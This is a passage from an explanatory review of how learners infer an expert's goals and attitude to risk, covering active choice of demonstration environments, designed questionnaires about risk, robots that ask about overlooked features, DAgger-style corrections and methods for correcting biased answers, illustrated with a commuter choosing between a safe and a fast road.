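where p is the chance of a crash and q is the probability that the commuter takes the safe road. When p is 0.01, the commuter nearly always takes the fast road, whether a crash costs 60 or 100. When p is 0.1, the two roads are almost equally good, and one choice gives about 11 times as much information as at 0.05 and about 2,000 times as much as at 0.01.

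The most informative value of p depends on how bad a crash is, which the learner doesn't yet know. Villin and colleagues therefore divide the learning into two phases.

1. In the warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn, until the learner has a reliable first estimate of the reward.
2. In the active phase, the program uses the current estimate to predict how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The expert demonstrates in the most informative one, the program updates its estimate, and the cycle repeats.

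After the warm-up, the learner's shortfall from the best policy is provably at most roughly proportional to d/N, where d is the number of independent features of the reward that the environments can reveal and N is the number of demonstrations. If the learner takes the environments in turn instead, the proven limit uses the number of environments in place of d. With 100 environments and 10 features, that limit is ten times higher.

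In one experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations in ten randomly generated environments. The table gives its largest shortfall, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly varied" sets, all ten environments were about equally different from each other. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
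|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL in each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the benefit came simply from using several environments. Active choice mattered more when some environments were redundant. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60. The version without the warm-up gave the best results, but the theoretical guarantee applies only to the version with it.

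The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

Choosing environments carefully can't make up for a poor set to choose from. Villin and colleagues proved that if a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal, some error remains however many demonstrations the expert gives. For example, a learner that can only choose between roads without crashes will never learn how large the penalty for a crash is. They also assume the expert judges policies by average reward, so their method can't infer the expert's attitude to risk.

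### Designing questions about risk

A questionnaire gives the learner more freedom than a set of roads, because its questions can involve any costs and odds. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) presents a way to design such questions, intended for automated financial advice. The learner starts with a list of candidate attitudes to risk. The main test used 36, one for each combination of three cost functions, four CVaR levels and three weightings of CVaR against the average.

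1. For each candidate, the program adds up the regret of the person's past answers by that candidate's standard. The program's confidence in a candidate falls exponentially as this total rises.
2. It takes the two candidates in which it has most confidence. For every available question, it multiplies the first candidate's regret for giving the second one's preferred answer by the second's regret for giving the first one's.
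3. It asks the question with the largest product and updates its confidence.

The product is zero if both candidates would give the same answer, and small if either would only slightly prefer its own answer to the other's. It is high only if both would clearly prefer their own answers.

Cheng and colleagues proved that for any two different attitudes of the kind they study, there is a question that people with those attitudes would answer differently, provided the possible outcomes include at least three different costs. If the expert is choosing between two roads that can only end in a safe arrival or the same crash, anyone who prefers lower costs will choose the road with fewer crashes, so the learner can't infer the expert's attitude to risk from the answer.

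They also proved that randomly chosen questions would eventually identify the right candidate. In simulations this took up to 5,000 questions. Designed questions took far fewer, but these results are again shown only as curves, and the proof doesn't cover designed questions. When the true attitude was missing from the list, designed questions led the program to the closest candidate, while random questions left it undecided. The simulated people always answered according to their true attitude, but real people don't always do so.

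*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) extended the approach to inconsistent answers. Its program also asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, but 1% of the time it picks two candidates at random instead, so that an early mistake doesn't permanently exclude the right one. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by 0.55 if the candidate agrees with the answer and by 0.45 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

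When two candidates disagree on a question, one answer therefore changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.22. If the person follows their true preference 60% of the time, 100 such questions produce about 20 more right answers than wrong ones, which gives odds of about 55 to 1 for the right candidate. If the person follows it 90% of the time, 25 questions provide the same evidence.

The simulations roughly matched this calculation. Liu and colleagues created choices between investments from historical data on 100 American stocks, and gave the program 19 candidate risk measures, including VaR, CVaR and measures of spread. When a simulated investor followed their preference 60% of the time, the program had a preliminary answer after about 100 questions. When the investor minimised CVaR at α = 0.05, which wasn't among the candidates, the program settled on CVaR at α = 0.1.

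Liu and colleagues also proved that the probability assigned to the wrong candidates eventually falls exponentially with the number of questions. But the proof uses only the evidence from the 1% of questions about random pairs. For the 60% investor and the settings in their simulations, the resulting limit is uninformative until the program has asked trillions of questions. The simulations are therefore a better guide to how many questions a real client would face. Most people would find even 100 questions about investments tedious.

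The method can handle random error as long as the person chooses their preferred option more than half the time on every question, but it treats a consistent distortion as a true preference. Liu and colleagues' second step trains a policy to minimise the risk measure identified from the questions, so an investor who overweights rare losses would get a portfolio chosen with the same overweighting.

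### Questions that separate the explanations

The learner can ask questions designed to distinguish between the explanations for why the commuter takes the safe road every day. Suppose the commuter believes whatever odds the learner states. The learner asks which road they would take if the chance of a crash were 5%, and again if it were 1%. It then asks whether they would choose a guaranteed crash or a guaranteed cost of 90.

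| Explanation | Crash chance 5% | Crash chance 1% | Certain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 | Safe road | Safe road | Crash |
| Overweights small probabilities | Safe road | Fast road | Crash |
| A crash costs 120 | Safe road | Fast road | Cost of 90 |
| Believed that 15% of trips end in a crash | Fast road | Fast road | Crash |

As before, only the commuter who minimises CVaR stays on the safe road at 1%. The last question is whether a crash is worse than 90. It involves no probabilities to distort, so it separates the commuter who overweights small probabilities from the one who rates a crash at 120.

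The CVaR minimiser only slightly prefers the safe road in the 1% question, because the fast road's CVaR of 10.5 is just 0.5 higher than the safe road's. If they chose noisily with β = 1, they would take the safe road only 62% of the time. A 2% chance works better because it raises the fast road's CVaR to 16, while the other three commuters still prefer that road. The product that Cheng and colleagues use to design questions also rises, from 1.4 at 1% to 9.4 at 2% for the CVaR minimiser and the commuter who overweights crashes.

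Questions about ordinary roads can't distinguish every pair of explanations. For example, one commuter might minimise average cost, with a crash costing 555, while another minimises CVaR, with a crash costing 60. When the chance of a crash on the fast road is at most 10%, the first commuter's average cost on that road equals the second's CVaR, so they give the same answers about every such road, at any toll. The certain choice distinguishes them, because only the first would accept a cost of 90 to avoid a certain crash.

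Few people have ever considered choosing a guaranteed crash, and their answers to such questions may not match what they would do. Answers also vary from day to day, as Tversky and Kahneman found with their students, so the learner would have to ask several versions of each question.

### Asking about what the expert overlooked

Experts may also fail to show what they want because they are attending to something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from this whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

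Their method measures how much each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either did or didn't attend to the feature, and infers which features the person probably neglected. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the features it asked about.

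In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave additional demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either asked without explanation, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. The researchers measured the change in the quality of the robot's behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test trajectories. Naming the feature improved quality by 0.021, while asking without explanation reduced it by 0.018 and showing what the robot had learned reduced it by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant, but the gain was small, and the study ensured that the robot always named the right feature.

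This method would not detect the commuter who overestimates the chance of a crash, because he or she takes the safe road every day and the program counts such consistency as a sign of attention.

### Corrections while the learner acts

The requests described so far help the learner discover what the expert wants. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), is instead meant to teach the learner what to do in the situations that its own mistakes create. The learner starts with a cloned policy, and the expert can share control in the early rounds. After each round, the learner retrains on all the expert's answers so far.

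Suppose the best policy in the learner's family would disagree with the expert in a fraction ε of all the states collected this way. After enough rounds, at least one of the learner's policies will disagree about that often in the states it visits itself. Its average cost then exceeds the expert's by at most about

u × H × ε,

where H is the number of steps and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With ε = 0.001, H = 200 and u = 1, the limit is 0.2, while the cloned policy that stayed off course after a mistake lost nearly 20. But if even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as H, and the limit again grows with the square of the trip's length. Like the limits for cloning, the guarantee covers only the average cost.

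Asking about every state would exhaust most experts. ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states, lets the designer set a target for how often the robot asks. It trains several copies of the policy and judges how unfamiliar a state is by how much their actions differ. A separate network estimates the chance of completing the task from that state. ThriftyDAgger sets thresholds for both measures using the states the robot has already visited, so that the robot asks only in the most unfamiliar states or those where it is least likely to succeed.

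Hoque and colleagues tested *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better. These gains reflect better use of people's attention, not the expert's attitude to danger. The program ranks a 30% chance of missing a turning as worse than a 2% chance of a crash. If missing the turning carries a loss of 2 and crashing a loss of 60, the average loss from the crash is twice as large.

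Thresholds can also become outdated when the expert's behaviour changes. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses the expert's feedback to keep them accurate. The robot puts an interval around the action it predicts and asks for help when the interval is wide. It widens the interval if the expert's action falls outside it and narrows it slightly if the action falls inside. For a target of one miss in ten, the robot might widen the interval by 0.09 after a miss and narrow it by 0.01 after a hit, so the changes balance when a tenth of the predictions miss.

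Experts don't label every step, so the program adjusts its prediction intervals more after answers it was less likely to receive. In tests with simulated and real robot arms, the robot detected changes in the expert's behaviour, asked for help more often than robots using other methods, and learned the new behaviour sooner. The intervals accurately predict what the expert will do, but if the expert misjudges a danger in the same way each time, the robot will become confident in the misjudgement and stop asking.

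### When the answers share the bias

In every version of DAgger, the learner treats the expert's answers as correct. The driver who overestimates the chance of braking, for example, keeps a gap of 5 when 3 would be best. If the learner drifts to a gap of 7 or 2 and asks what the driver would have done, the driver will tell it to return to 5, so asking more questions trains the learner to keep the wrong gap more reliably.

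Villin and colleagues proved a similar result for their own method. If the expert is slightly wrong about the goal, the learner's shortfall is at most roughly

(an error that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (the expert's own shortfall).

They write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". Error also remains, however many demonstrations the learner sees, if it misjudges how consistently the expert chooses, and this error grows with the square of the mismatch.

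This result assumes that a single, slightly wrong goal would explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. A commuter who overweights small probabilities violates this assumption because, as the earlier toll example showed, their choices imply a different crash cost at each crash rate. The result therefore doesn't limit the damage from this bias. But a learner that asks about both crash rates can see that no fixed crash cost explains the answers, which it could not discover by watching one road. The CVaR minimiser's answers don't reveal a mismatch, because they imply the same crash cost of 555 at both rates.

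One way to correct biased answers is to start with questions whose answers the designer already knows. *MIND MELD* (Schrum et al., 2022) does this for people who give poor corrections when they aren't in control of a car, such as correcting too much or too late.

1. Each person first gives corrections in calibration tasks for which the designer knows the best ones.
2. A neural network summarises how that person's corrections tend to differ from the best ones.
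3. When the person later teaches a new task, a second network uses the summary to adjust each correction before the learner trains on it.

In a driving-simulator user study by Schrum and colleagues, learners trained with this method reached the goal more often than those trained with the comparison methods (p < 0.001). They also finished closer to the goal on average (p = 0.006), and participants rated them more highly (p = 0.008). The method corrects errors that go in the same direction each time, which averaging over more answers does not.

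Calibration needs a right answer, which exists for steering towards a target but not for how much a person should mind a crash. It could still help with beliefs about how likely a crash is. A designer could show the commuter recordings of roads with known crash rates and ask for estimates. If the commuter consistently reported 15% for roads where the true rate was 5%, the learner could correct for that elsewhere, provided the commuter misjudges real roads in the same way. If the commuter reported 5% and still preferred the safe road, the learner would need to ask the questions about preferences instead.

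### Combining risk, bias and questions

None of these methods infers an attitude to risk, corrects systematic bias and chooses its own questions.

| Method | Attitude to risk | Systematic bias | Chooses what or when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active risk-sensitive IRL | Infers a risk envelope | Treats it as a preference | Yes |
| Designed questions about risk | Picks from a list | Treats it as a preference | Yes |
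| Active choice of environments | None | Leaves it in the learned goal | Yes |
| Requests about neglected features | None | Corrects only inattention | Yes |
| ThriftyDAgger | Estimates only the chance of failure | Copies it | Yes |
| MIND MELD | None | Corrects it if calibration answers exist | No |
| Prospect-theory models | Infers or assumes a distortion | Corrects it if the assumed form is right | No |

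These methods could be combined. Liu and colleagues' framework allows almost any distortion of probabilities, so its candidates could include both CVaR and prospect theory's weighting function. Calibration with known crash rates could address the expert's false beliefs before the questions begin, and questions about guaranteed outcomes could measure how bad the expert considers a crash.

The learner would then know how the commuter weighs a crash, but the designer would still have to decide which ways of weighing it count as mistakes. One option is to tell the commuter the consequences of their habit and ask whether they want to keep it. The answer may depend on the wording. The commuter might tell the machine to take the fast road on hearing that it would save them about 560 a year, but refuse on hearing that it would mean about 12 crashes a year.
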